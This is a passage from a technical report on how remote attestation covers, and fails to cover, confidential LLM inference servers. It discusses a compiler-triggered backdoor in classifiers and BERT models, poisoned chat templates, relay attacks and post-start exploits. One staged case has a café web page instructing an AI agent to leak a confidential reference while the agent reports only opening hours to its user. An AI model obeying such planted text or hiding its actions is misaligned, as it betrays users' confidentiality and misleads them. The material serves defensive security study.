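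The attack relies on rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Compilers reorder arithmetic to save time. In the models that Chen and colleagues measured first, the effect on the output was at most about one part in a million, and the compiled version made the same decision as the original on all 100 sampled inputs.

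But a neural network contains many cut-offs, which pass on values above a threshold and replace the rest with zero. If the threshold in the toy example were 1.005, the first order of addition would produce zero and the second would produce a signal. Chen and colleagues trained models in which a value exceeds such a threshold only if the input contains a trigger and the model has been compiled. The later layers learn to turn that signal into the attacker's chosen label.

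The tests covered 36 combinations of six image classifiers, three compilers and two types of hardware (a CPU and a GPU). Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models about the same as clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked more than 99.8% of the time in 32 combinations and about 97% of the time in the other four. The compiled and original models agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary pictures, so a developer comparing them on such pictures would see almost no difference. With BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models used as text classifiers, the trigger's success rate rose from between 1% and 19% before compilation to 99% after.

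The attack can also target a single combination of compiler and hardware. One model responded to its trigger 99.79% of the time after PyTorch's compiler had prepared it for a GPU, but only at chance level under the other five combinations. Testing such a model on a laptop would not show how it behaves in the data centre.

Chen and colleagues then examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which no attacker had prepared for this purpose. For 31 of them, they found inputs that the model classified differently after compilation. This is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because they searched for inputs on which the model's top two scores were nearly tied, and almost any disturbance can reverse the order of such scores. Still, the finding shows that compiling a model can change its decisions without anyone intending it.

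The weight hash matches in this attack because the victim has the same file that the attacker published. The compiler's measurement also matches because the compiler is genuine. Only tests of the compiled model on the hardware that will run it could reveal the backdoor, and those tests would need to include an input close enough to the trigger.

### Altered components and approved harmful ones

None of the later attacks was run against a server with attestation, so the claim that attestation would have helped is inferred from how measurement works. The claim also assumes that the measurement record covers the component that was changed, which is far from automatic for a component such as a template that the server reads after start-up. If the record does cover it, attestation reveals that the component differs from the approved one, and whether this helps depends on where the approval came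 from.

| Component | The measurement differs from the reference value if | The measurement matches if |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | the reference comes from the developer's own template | the operator computed the reference from the poisoned download |
| Computation graph | somebody altered the graph after the operator approved it | the operator received the graph already altered |
| Runtime extension | the approved server image lacks the extension | the operator installed it as an accelerator and approved the image |
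| LiteLLM | the approved image contains an earlier release | the operator rebuilt the image with the compromised release |
| Compiler | somebody has modified the compiler | the compiler is genuine, as it was in the experiment |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires a dishonest operator. A company that installs updates promptly, as usually advised, could have built the bad LiteLLM release into its server image, published the new digest in good faith, and passed every check from then on. The attestation report would have accurately proved to the client that the server was running the compromised software. Rahaman and colleagues similarly say of their own attack that attestation and signed packages make it harder to insert a malicious extension but do not constrain approved code once it has loaded.

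Much of the security therefore depends on the quality of the approval, which the experiments suggest varies a lot between components. Templates are the easiest to review because they are short, readable text, and Fogel and colleagues count only 3,130 distinct ones across roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. A few people could read them all, but they would need to keep reviewing new ones, because operators customise templates and a verifier that accepted only the developer's version would reject many legitimate servers. Automatic scanning could help. The researchers say that a scanner for suspicious combinations of template features would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but they expect an attacker who knew about the scanner to get around it.

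Extensions are much harder to judge. Rahaman and colleagues point out that legitimate extensions perform many of the same operations as theirs, and that the access a harmless one needs depends on the chip it supports. They suggest giving each extension only the access its job requires, and rerunning a sample of its work on a different system to see whether the results agree, but they leave both ideas to future work. Reviewing the compiler would not help against the compiler attack, since its reordering of arithmetic is a normal and useful optimisation. The attacker put the harmful part in the weights before publication, and it has no effect until the compiler compiles the model.

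Attestation is still useful when an approved component turns out to be harmful. If a LiteLLM version is found to be bad, a client can work out which of its conversations went through an affected server, provided it has kept the reports and the measurements can be traced to particular releases. An operator that has committed to one public digest also can't give a single customer a different template without that customer's check failing. And because the compiler attack can depend on one combination of compiler and hardware, a tester can use a record of both to reproduce that combination. This doesn't protect the first victim, but it limits how long an attack can continue unnoticed elsewhere once someone has recognised it.

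It is uncertain how far these results apply to the largest commercial services. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and the researchers could download or train all of the models themselves. Companies that serve proprietary models presumably write their own templates and don't download their weights from strangers, which would block the route that Fogel and colleagues used. But their staff and build systems already have the write access that an outside attacker would have to gain, and none of these experiments tested the internal reviews meant to control that access.

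The compiler result is the hardest to extrapolate to language model servers. It concerns classifiers that make one decision per input, on a fixed compiled program. A busy language model server processes requests in changing batches, which can change the order of the arithmetic. That might make a backdoor built on rounding unreliable, or it might give an attacker more rounding differences to work with.

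## How a chain of measurements reaches the serving program and its settings

An attestation report can expose a poisoned template or an added package only if the measurements extend that far up the serving stack. One example is a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU that runs vLLM in a confidential VM built on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The host (the physical machine and the hypervisor that runs its VMs) belongs to a company the client doesn't trust. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a real research system with a similar setup. It runs vLLM 0.31 with an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud, but on AMD processors.

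Seven fields of a TDX report matter for this server. The contents of the first five rows follow Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*.

| Field | Contents | What supplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Digest of the VM's firmware | The processor, while it builds the VM |
| RTMR[0] | Firmware settings | The firmware |
| RTMR[1] | Boot loader | The firmware |
| RTMR[2] | Kernel and its command line | The boot loader |
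| RTMR[3] | Free for other uses | Software inside the VM |
| MRCONFIGID | Digest of a configuration document | The host, at launch |
| REPORTDATA | Digest of a nonce and a public key | Software inside the VM, for each report |

### From the firmware to the root filesystem

The host supplies the firmware, and the processor hashes it into MRTD. The host can supply any firmware, but different firmware gives a different MRTD, and nothing can alter the value afterwards. Documentation in the source tree of QEMU, a common open-source hypervisor program, describes two firmware builds for TDX, only one of which removes the hypervisor from the trusted components. A verifier that accepts the other build's MRTD is still trusting the host.

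The four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) follow the extend rule with the SHA-384 hash. The firmware measures the settings it receives from the host into RTMR[0] and the boot loader into RTMR[1]. The boot loader then measures the kernel and its command line into RTMR[2]. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Secure bootloader for Confidential Computing* list the initial disk among the items measured by GRUB, a widely used boot loader.

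Each step depends on the previous program taking its measurements correctly. A kernel can also start without a separate boot loader, through a small piece of start-up code attached to the kernel itself. That code must then take the measurements, and Linux developers had to add support for this, according to the Launchpad bug report *TD Measurement support for kernel cmdline/initrd sections from EFI stub*. The layout also varies. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the kernel, initial disk and boot arguments in one file and measures it into RTMR[1]. A verifier therefore needs to know how a VM boots before it can interpret the registers.

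Python, vLLM's libraries and most other programs are on a disk so large that hashing all of it at every start would be slow. dm-verity, a feature of the Linux kernel, solves this with a tree of hashes. When the operator builds the disk image, a tool hashes every block, packs the digests into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until only one digest, the root hash, is left.

For example, a 4 GiB filesystem has 2^20 blocks of 4 KiB. A block holds 128 SHA-256 digests, so the digests of the data fill 8,192 blocks. The digests of those blocks fill 64 more, and the digests of those 64 fit into a single block, whose hash is the root hash. When a program reads a block of data, the kernel computes at most four hashes, one for the data and one for each of the three blocks above it, and compares the last with the root hash. If anyone has changed the data, a comparison fails and the kernel returns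 an error.

The root hash is short enough to put on the kernel's command line. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) does this, and uses a script on the initial disk to check the root filesystem against the hash before the kernel uses that filesystem. Because the command line is measured, changing one library on the disk causes either a failed read or a different register value. The filesystem has to be read-only, since even a legitimate write would change the root hash.

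### Why default reports stop at the firmware or kernel

Many attestation reports cover much less than this. Galanou and colleagues explain that the processor records its evidence while it sets up the VM, so the report usually reflects only the firmware. In some setups it also covers the kernel, initial disk and command line. Applications and containers are loaded later, from a disk or over the network, so the processor does not record them. Unless software inside the VM measures them, the report is the same whichever applications or containers the operator runs.

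AMD's counterpart to TDX, SEV-SNP, shows this more starkly because it has a single launch measurement and no registers for software to extend afterwards. As the host places each page of memory into the new VM, AMD's secure processor updates the launch digest LD, following a rule that Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives as

LD := H(LD || page || page metadata)

On Google Cloud, those pages hold the virtual firmware, the starting state of each virtual processor, and some special pages whose structure is measured but whose contents are not. They don't include the kernel. Measured direct boot covers it by placing hashes of the kernel, initial disk and command line in the firmware, which checks all three during boot. Because the firmware is measured, a change to any of the three also changes the launch digest. Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential-computing software, also gives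 the expected digest in advance to the secure processor, which aborts the launch if the digest it computes differs.

Cloud providers often also offer a virtual TPM, whose registers cover more of the software stack. But Galanou and colleagues object that it typically runs outside the VM, so a client that relies on it is trusting the host again. Google Cloud's virtual TPM also records a firmware version number instead of the full digest so that routine updates don't break verification, which means the client learns less about the firmware.

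### Containers, arguments and mounts

Operators usually run vLLM in a container, which packages a program with its libraries. A container image is easy to identify by its digest, but the configuration it runs under is harder to verify because Kubernetes, the software that usually places containers on machines, is designed to be able to change it. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and Kulke (2025) points out in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* that it can and will adjust a user's pod specification, for instance by adding environment variables. Galanou and colleagues add that it can insert extra containers without the workload's owner noticing.

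Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in its own confidential VM. Its boot measurements cover the operating system but not the container images or the pod specification, a gap that Yang and colleagues criticise. The project's manual, *Init-Data*, describes how to cover both with a configuration document called init-data. CORDE uses this document to bind image digests, start-up commands and mounts, the places where the container attaches outside files.

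Edgeless Systems' *Policies* documents the process for Contrast, the company's product built on similar parts:

1. Before deployment, a tool reads the operator's Kubernetes files and writes a policy. The policy fixes the digest of each image, the command and its arguments, and the permitted environment variables.
2. The tool puts the policy into the init-data document.
3. At launch, the host hashes the document and passes the digest to the processor, which includes it in the report as MRCONFIGID. On AMD the field is HOSTDATA.
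4. Inside the VM, a small program hashes the document it has received and stops the start if the result differs from MRCONFIGID.
5. The Kata agent, which starts containers at the host's request, refuses every request that the policy doesn't allow.

The untrusted host can supply the digest because the client's verifier compares it with a reference value. Step 4 prevents the host from getting an approved digest into the report while giving the VM a different document. The program that performs step 4 is part of the measured VM image, so the boot measurements protect the check.

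Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns against using the default policy in production because it is permissive. At a minimum, an operator has to disable the request that runs new commands in a container, or a cluster administrator could use it to get at sensitive data. The report would still include a permissive policy's digest, so a client that checked only for a valid signature would miss the problem.

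Two other methods record what loads instead of restricting it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes executables, libraries and configuration files as programs open them, and extends a TPM register, usually number 10, with each digest. Programs that start in parallel may open the same files in a different order each time, which changes the register's final value. Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation*, the manual of an earlier AI service, therefore says that a verifier can't compare this register with a constant and has to check each entry in the event log against a policy. Galanou and colleagues note that in a VM with several tenants, the log would also reveal each tenant's activity to the others.

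The remaining method uses the register RTMR[3]. According to the Linux kernel's interface documentation (2025), programs have been able to extend this register since version 6.16 by writing exactly 48 bytes to a file. A start-up program could hash the vLLM image and its arguments, then extend the register with both digests.

Yang and colleagues use a mixture of methods in their system, where several pods share one VM. During set-up, an agent extends RTMR[3] with its own configuration and public key, then stops extending it. When a pod asks for a report, the agent puts a digest of the pod's identity and specification into REPORTDATA. The register therefore doesn't change when pods are added or removed. However, the processor signs whatever the agent puts in REPORTDATA, so the pod's identity is only as reliable as the agent's code.

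### The GPU's report

The processor's measurements don't cover the firmware on a separate GPU, so the GPU signs its own report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, explains that the GPU derives its signing key from measurements of its firmware and a secret fused into the chip. A chain of five certificates connects the key to NVIDIA. The report identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to fetch reference values from NVIDIA, then compares the report's measurements with those values.

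The GPU must also be in confidential-computing mode. In this mode, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the link between the confidential VM and the GPU and the links between GPUs. Without it, prompts and weights would be exposed to the host on their way to the GPU, even if the VM's memory were protected.

A client can verify the TDX and GPU reports together or let the VM verify the GPU's. CORDE takes the second approach. A program in its measured configuration checks the GPU's report and mode, and vLLM starts only if both pass. This is simpler for clients, but they still need to know that the program is strict enough. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation fails with a mismatch in one measurement, and the workaround is to stop the VM completely and start it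 again. Problems like this might tempt operators to relax the program's checks.

The GPU's report contains little information about the code that multiplies the model's matrices. That code comes from vLLM and its libraries, so the container image's digest has to cover it.

### Adding the weights

Model weights are usually too large and change too often to go into the container image. In CORDE, the image instead contains the expected digests of the weight, tokenizer and configuration files. A loader downloads the files, hashes them and lets vLLM load the model only if every digest matches. Writing H for the hash function at each level, the chain is

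d = H(weight file)

c = H(image containing vLLM, the loader and d)

MRCONFIGID = H(document containing c and the start-up arguments)

Changing the weights changes d, so the loader would reject them unless somebody also changed the loader's list. Changing that list would change c, and therefore MRCONFIGID.

The measurements now include the operating system too, which addresses much of Dumford and Scheirer's worry about an untrustworthy one. The host still controls the disk and could swap a file between the check and the loading if nothing protected the file's integrity. CORDE's inference containers keep temporary files in the VM's protected memory, which presumably prevents such a swap.

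The other way to bring in the weights is designed to protect their owner. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model provider ships encrypted weights, and a key service releases the key only to a VM that has passed attestation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the steps. An agent in the VM collects attestation reports from the processor and GPU and sends them to the key service. The key service passes them to a verifier, which compares them with reference values and may send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's own service. If the reports pass, the agent receives a token and exchanges it for the key, and the VM decrypts the model in protected memory.

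Key release gives the owner good evidence that the host never saw the weights. A client learns that the key service approved the VM, but can tell which model the key decrypted only if the measured configuration also fixes the model's digest. The client also depends on the key service's policy, which it may never have seen. An operator can combine the two methods. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists a digest and a signature among the requirements for fetching model files.

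### Binding the report to the client's connection

A client can check every field described so far and still send its prompt to the wrong machine. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, authenticates the holder of a certificate, while attestation authenticates a VM, and neither check alone shows that both concern the same machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attack that exploits this gap, which it calls an endpoint-substitution relay.

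Suppose an attacker controls a server with a valid certificate for the service. The client connects to it and sends a nonce. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine VM, receives a fresh, correctly signed report and passes it back to the client. Every measurement matches, so the client sends its question about the rental contract. The attacker reads the question, forwards it to the genuine VM and returns the genuine answer. The client sees nothing wrong, and the nonce doesn't reveal the attack because the report is recent.

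The REPORTDATA field prevents this. Software in the VM generates a key pair and puts a digest of the nonce and the public key into the field before the processor signs the report. The client then checks that the digest matches its nonce and the public key that authenticated its TLS connection. The attacker can't authenticate with the VM's public key without the private key, and if it uses its own key, the digest doesn't match. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* describes a field of this kind.

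The protection lasts only as long as the private key stays in the VM. Some designs bind the report to a long-lived certificate key, which may also exist on gateways and in backups. Gu and colleagues show that someone who steals such a key can use it to set up new connections and present reports that still match it. Their system, TLSLatch, binds the report to the one-time key material of the current connection and holds back the client's data until verification succeeds. They mostly evaluated its speed, so the case for its security rests on the analysis of the protocol.

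To balance load, many services need a gateway that ends the client's TLS connection. The client then has to encrypt prompts a second time to keep them secret from the gateway, so that only the attested VM has the key to decrypt them.

### One launch flag and one sampling setting

Suppose the approved arguments for the vLLM container include `--dtype bfloat16`, and the operator adds `--quantization fp8` to serve more clients per GPU. The added flag reduces the precision of the weights only in GPU memory, so the weight hash still matches and the loader's check passes. Under a policy like Contrast's, with the reference values fixed beforehand, the result depends on what else the operator changes.

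| What the operator changes | Report field that changes | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The flag in the Kubernetes file | None | In the VM, where the Kata agent refuses to start vLLM |
| The flag and the policy | MRCONFIGID | At the client's verifier |
| The flag and the policy, while the host supplies the old digest | None | In the VM, where the init-data check stops the start |
| The same, plus the program that checks init-data | RTMR[2], through the root hash on the command line | At the client's verifier |
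| The flag, the policy and the client's reference value | MRCONFIGID | Nowhere |

In the second row, the VM starts and answers requests normally, so only a client that compares MRCONFIGID with a reference value will notice the change. The comparison shows that the document differs, but not how. To find the new flag, somebody has to obtain the document, confirm its digest and read it. The last row is another case of the approval problem, since an operator that supplies its own reference values can approve the coarser model.

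Even a strict policy can miss some settings. Edgeless Systems lists limitations of Contrast, two of which directly affect vLLM. First, the policy blocks unexpected environment variables but lets the host leave out expected ones. CORDE sets `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` so that other requests in a batch don't affect a request's numerical results. Under Contrast's policy, a host could omit that variable without failing a check. The operator could prevent this by setting it in a script inside the image. Second, Contrast doesn't check the contents of mounted volumes other than the container's root volume. If the approved arguments include `--chat-template /config/template.jinja` and that file is on such a volume, somebody could replace the template without changing the flag, the policy or MRCONFIGID.

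A sampling parameter that arrives with a request is different. If the client's request sets the temperature to 1, the sampler uses the scores unchanged. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "non", "oui" and "cela", the probability of "non" is 0.665. At a temperature of 2, the sampler divides the scores by 2, so the powers of e become 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which sum to 5.367. The probability of "non" falls to 2.718/5.367 = 0.506.

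None of the measurement fields changes between the two requests. MRTD and the RTMRs hold digests of software, MRCONFIGID holds the digest of a document from launch, and the temperature is a number in a message that vLLM reads from memory. This is fine if the client chose the temperature, but a gateway that ends the client's TLS connection could change it from 1 to 2 on the way, and the report would look the same. Protecting a per-request setting requires an encrypted channel that ends inside the VM and measured code that uses the value it receives. The server's default temperature is easier to protect because it comes from a file that the loader can check.

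### Attackers inside and outside the threat model

If every link is in place, the reference values come from a party the client trusts, and the hardware works as designed, a host administrator can't read prompts from the VM's memory or change the program there. Laboratory attacks have broken the hardware assumption. If someone swaps the container image or alters a launch setting, either the Kata agent refuses the change or the MRCONFIGID is different. These guarantees apply to what loaded at the start, and maintaining them while a server runs for months takes further measures. Audits have also found deployed chains with missing links.

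The host can still switch the service off or refuse to start it. NVIDIA excludes such availability attacks from its design, along with flaws in the application itself. Yang et al., Galanou et al. and Shiina et al. all exclude side channels, which reveal secrets through signals such as timing. If vLLM has a bug that leaks one user's prompt to another, the measurements will still match on every server with that bug.

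The approved software may also send data out by design. Shiina and colleagues point out that running in a confidential VM doesn't restrict a program's network traffic, so a client has to know what the program does as well as which program it is. Their automated checks cover the agent code around vLLM but not vLLM itself, which they trust to keep users' requests separate and to communicate only inside the service.

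They also staged a case in which the approved software does harm without any bug in the usual sense. A user gave an AI agent a made-up confidential reference, told it not to share the reference, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the reference to another address. The agent followed it and reported only the opening hours to the user. No attacker had changed the image, the settings or the weights, so attestation would have passed. CORDE logged the outgoing request in a record the user could inspect, but by the time the user could see it, the reference had left the VM.

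## What attestation can report after the server has started

Every software digest in the chain from MRTD to the weight file was computed before vLLM answered its first request. The server may then run for weeks, and its memory changes constantly, so even a fresh report describes an earlier state. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, or TOCTOU.

*Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes two ways an attacker can run code that differs from the code attested. In the first, an attacker who has compromised a device keeps a record of the correct code and returns it to the verifier while different code runs. In the second, the attacker modifies code after it has loaded into memory but before it runs. The review gives nonces as the usual countermeasure, but they stop only the first attack. In the second, the digest was recorded before the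 code was modified, so even a fresh report doesn't show the change.

The policy determines how often a machine has to attest. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and NVIDIA, write that a machine can attest at launch and periodically while the TEE runs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event".

### What changes without a new measurement

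In the example server, a loader hashes the weight file and vLLM copies the weights to the GPU, perhaps quantizing them on the way. After that, nothing compares the GPU's copy with the digest. The GPU's own report doesn't verify that copy either, because it is based on measurements taken when the GPU booted, as an article in ACM Queue explains for the H100.

An inference server can load new adapters while it is running. vLLM allows this only if the operator sets the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, and its manual advises against doing so in production. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, part of the manual for its serving software Dynamo, presents this as an ordinary feature. Dynamo's workers load and unload adapters without restarting, and fetch them from local files, S3 cloud storage or Hugging Face. This is useful to an operator with a hundred customers who each have their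 own adapter. The client could learn from the measured settings that the server accepts new adapters, but not which adapter was used for a given answer.

Python code can also arrive with a model, and a measured setting may not stop it from running. A client might see in the approved arguments that the operator has turned off `--trust-remote-code`. But according to *CVE-2026-27893* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), two model files in vLLM hardcoded the opposite value. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, a malicious model repository could therefore run its own code despite the operator's setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* describes a related flaw, in which vLLM ran Python modules from a model's repository at start-up without checking the setting. The attestation report would have given the flag correctly in both cases. A loader that checks every file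 in the repository against a digest, including the Python files, would have given better protection than the flag.

SGLang, another open-source server program, has an option for custom logit processors, which are code that edits scores before the sampler chooses. In May 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, reported that with this option on, part of SGLang loaded Python objects without validating them. An outsider could exploit this to run code on the server. The measured settings would show that the option was on, but they would not include the outsider's code, which would arrive after the measurement.

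The server also chooses or compiles some of its GPU code after start-up. NVIDIA describes an autotuner in FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, that times several candidates and keeps the fastest for each input size. Two servers with identical measurements could therefore run different routines. Servers also compile some routines only when they need them. The compiler and source code can both be in the measured image, which limits what an attacker could do, but the report has no digest of the compiled result. If the server caches compiled routines on an unmeasured disk, somebody could replace them. The autotuner also makes the compiler backdoor from Chen and colleagues' experiment harder to investigate, because a record of the compiler and hardware may not be enough to reproduce the arithmetic.

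### A request that takes over the server

Most of these changes require an operator's permissions or a poisoned model, but some flaws in server programs give similar power to anyone who can send a request. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes one such flaw in vLLM, present from version 0.8.3 and fixed in 0.14.1. If a client sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker has to guess them, and the leak reduced the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker who combined the leak with a second flaw, in a JPEG 2000 decoder, could run their own code on the server.

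Suppose the server that answers the rental-contract question runs vLLM 0.14.0 with a model that accepts images, in a confidential VM whose digests all match. The attacker's image arrives over the same encrypted connection customers use. The attacker's code then runs inside vLLM's process, where it can read prompts, overwrite weights in GPU memory, or add 2 to the score of "oui". The code needs no new file on disk and no change to the launch document, so MRTD, the RTMRs and MRCONFIGID do not change.

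The next client sends a fresh nonce and gets back a genuine report that passes every check. Binding the report to the connection doesn't help, because the connection ends in the approved VM. Memory encryption doesn't help either, because the processor decrypts memory for programs inside the VM. The database entry doesn't cover confidential VMs, so this scenario is an inference, but the flaw as described doesn't depend on the host. The host's administrator, whom the TEE is meant to keep out, can't read the VM's memory but could get in by sending it an image, as any client can.

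*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes a similar chain in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. An oversized request produced an error message containing the name of a private shared memory region. Triton lets clients name a memory region for their inputs and outputs, but it did not check whether the region was theirs. An attacker could therefore use the leaked name to read and write Triton's internal data. Wiz says this could lead to complete control of the server, but it withheld the final steps. It lists stolen models and manipulated responses among the consequences.

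Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025 and NVIDIA published the fix on 4 August, so for those 81 days even a fully updated server was vulnerable and would have passed attestation.

Once a flaw is public, attestation becomes useful again because a verifier can reject the digests of vulnerable versions, provided a safe version exists. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published six unpatched flaws in SGLang after failing to coordinate with the project's maintainers. Two allowed code execution through endpoints that load adapters or replace the model's weights. CERT/CC advised keeping the server away from untrusted networks and disabling unused endpoints. A verifier could have enforced the second measure by requiring a configuration with those endpoints off.

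### Bit flips in GPU memory

Weights can change even if no program writes to them. Memory chips store bits as electric charges, and rapidly accessing one row of cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips. This is called Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, and flipped eight bits across the four memory banks they tested.

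They used four of those flips against five image classifiers whose weights were 16-bit numbers. In that format, changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips changed that bit, and each reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 71.3% to about 0.1%. The other two changed less significant bits and had almost no effect. The researchers made up to 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and shifted the victim's memory each time so that a different weight sat on the weak cell. Eight attempts were usually enough.

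People would soon notice a classifier that is wrong 99.9% of the time, so this attack is closer to sabotage than to a hidden backdoor. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a more precise attack. It flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in memory, to gain read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. An attacker with that access could presumably make the same kind of small, targeted weight edits that Tanveer made to a file.

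Both attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits used to repair single flips, was off. Operators have some reason to leave ECC off, because it slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. Turning it on seemed an adequate defence until this year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. With ECC on, their A6000 had an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until it was reset. They also found that the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting such an error, and that programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. ECC can fail to detect three flips that are close together. The researchers used these effects to gain elevated privileges on a GPU with ECC on.

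The evidence doesn't extend to the H100 in the example server. The vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory, while data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use stacked memory called HBM, which has built-in error correction. *GPUHammer* reports no flips on an A100, and *GPUBreach* says that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on HBM server GPUs. Confidential-computing mode also gives the whole GPU to one VM, which removes the neighbouring tenant that the GPUHammer attack needs. An attacker who had entered that VM through a vLLM flaw could run GPU programs there, but would have much easier ways to change the weights. The results matter more for shared workstation GPUs, where a flipped weight would leave both the file's hash and any TPM record of the boot unchanged.

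### Preventing changes or recording them

The available remedies cover different kinds of change. The last column refers to checking random parts of the model's weights while the server runs.

| Change after start-up | Log every file before use | Disable dynamic loading | Extend a register on each reload | Sample weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator loads an adapter from a file | Recorded, if the log covers adapter files | Prevented | Recorded | Missed if the base weights stay the same |
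| Client sends an adapter inside a request | Missed | Prevented | Recorded | Missed if the base weights stay the same |
| Attacker exploits a memory flaw and edits the weights | Missed | Missed | Missed | May be found |
| Attacker exploits a memory flaw and edits the scores | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A bit flips in a weight | Missed | Missed | Missed | May be found |

A file log such as IMA's misses changes that don't involve a file. For example, one of the SGLang endpoints in CERT/CC's July warning accepts an adapter inside the request itself. GPU code that the server compiles and passes directly to the driver can also bypass the log.

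Disabling dynamic loading is the simplest remedy for an operator who serves a fixed model. In vLLM, the operator only has to leave the environment variable unset, and a policy like Contrast's stops the host from adding it. Operators who need many adapters can disable dynamic loading only if they list every permitted adapter in the measured configuration.

For those operators, the server can hash each adapter and extend a register such as RTMR[3] with the digest before loading it. The client receives the event log with the report and checks it against the register. If the server started with register value r0 and then loaded adapters a and b, the register holds

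r2 = H(H(r0 || H(a)) || H(b))

Unloading adapter a doesn't remove it from r2, because software can't reverse an extension. The client learns that both adapters have been in memory, but has to trust the server program to report which one handled its request. The register could also reveal something about other customers, since each new adapter changes the value that everybody sees.

The extension also happens only if the loading code requests it, so an attacker who controls vLLM's process can write an adapter into GPU memory without making that request. The attacker cannot alter earlier entries, so if the takeover came through a malicious adapter that the server logged before loading, the evidence would survive. An attack through the vLLM image flaw would leave no such entry.

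### Why more frequent reports may add nothing

In periodic re-attestation, the client requests a new report from the machine at regular intervals, such as every hour or every minute. This detects changes that are recorded in a register. If the server extends a register on each reload and the client requests a report every ten minutes, an unapproved adapter goes unnoticed for at most ten minutes, and for five on average if it loads at a random moment.

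When the hardware signs a report, it copies the current register values without inspecting memory. Those values stay the same until software extends them. Suppose the last extension happened at 9:05 and an attacker took over vLLM at 10:00. A report at 11:00 still contains the values from 9:05. Requesting reports more often doesn't reveal the takeover. A client that asks for one every second receives 3,600 reports between 10:00 and 11:00, all with fresh nonces, valid signatures and the values from 9:05.

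Restarting the server regularly does more against this attacker, because a restart discards whatever the attacker changed in memory and the machine measures everything again as it loads. The flaw remains, though, so the attacker can send the same image again.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) proposes that the hardware record when the memory covered by the report was last modified. The verifier chooses a cutoff time and accepts the report only if the last modification came before it. The paper proves that software on the device can't hide a later change, provided that the hardware updates the record on every write and the cryptography holds. This could suit model weights, which should stay constant once loaded. But the TDX and NVIDIA reports described earlier don't include this time, and a Rowhammer flip isn't a write, so it presumably wouldn't update the record.

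### Sampling the weights in memory

Another approach is to keep measuring the model itself while it runs. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this on phones and similar devices, where the manufacturer wants to stop resellers from replacing the approved model. Before shipping a device, the manufacturer adjusts each layer of the model slightly so that secret inputs produce a watermark, a secret pattern of bits, in the layer's output. While the model runs, a protected program on the device periodically picks a few layers at random, copies them into its own memory, feeds them the secret inputs and checks for the watermark. If a layer fails the check, the device resets.

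Checking only some of the layers saves time but allows an altered one to escape. If a model has N layers, an attacker alters t of them, and each round checks k, the probability that r rounds all miss the change is

P = [C(N − t, k) / C(N, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues check 4 of the 32 layers every 100 tokens. If the attacker has altered one layer, a round misses it with probability C(31, 4)/C(32, 4) = 31,465/35,960 = 0.875. This is the same as 28/32, the chance that the altered layer is among the 28 that the round skips. Ten rounds miss it with probability 0.875^10, or about 0.26.

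| Rounds | Tokens generated | Miss probability, 1 layer altered | Miss probability, 4 layers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
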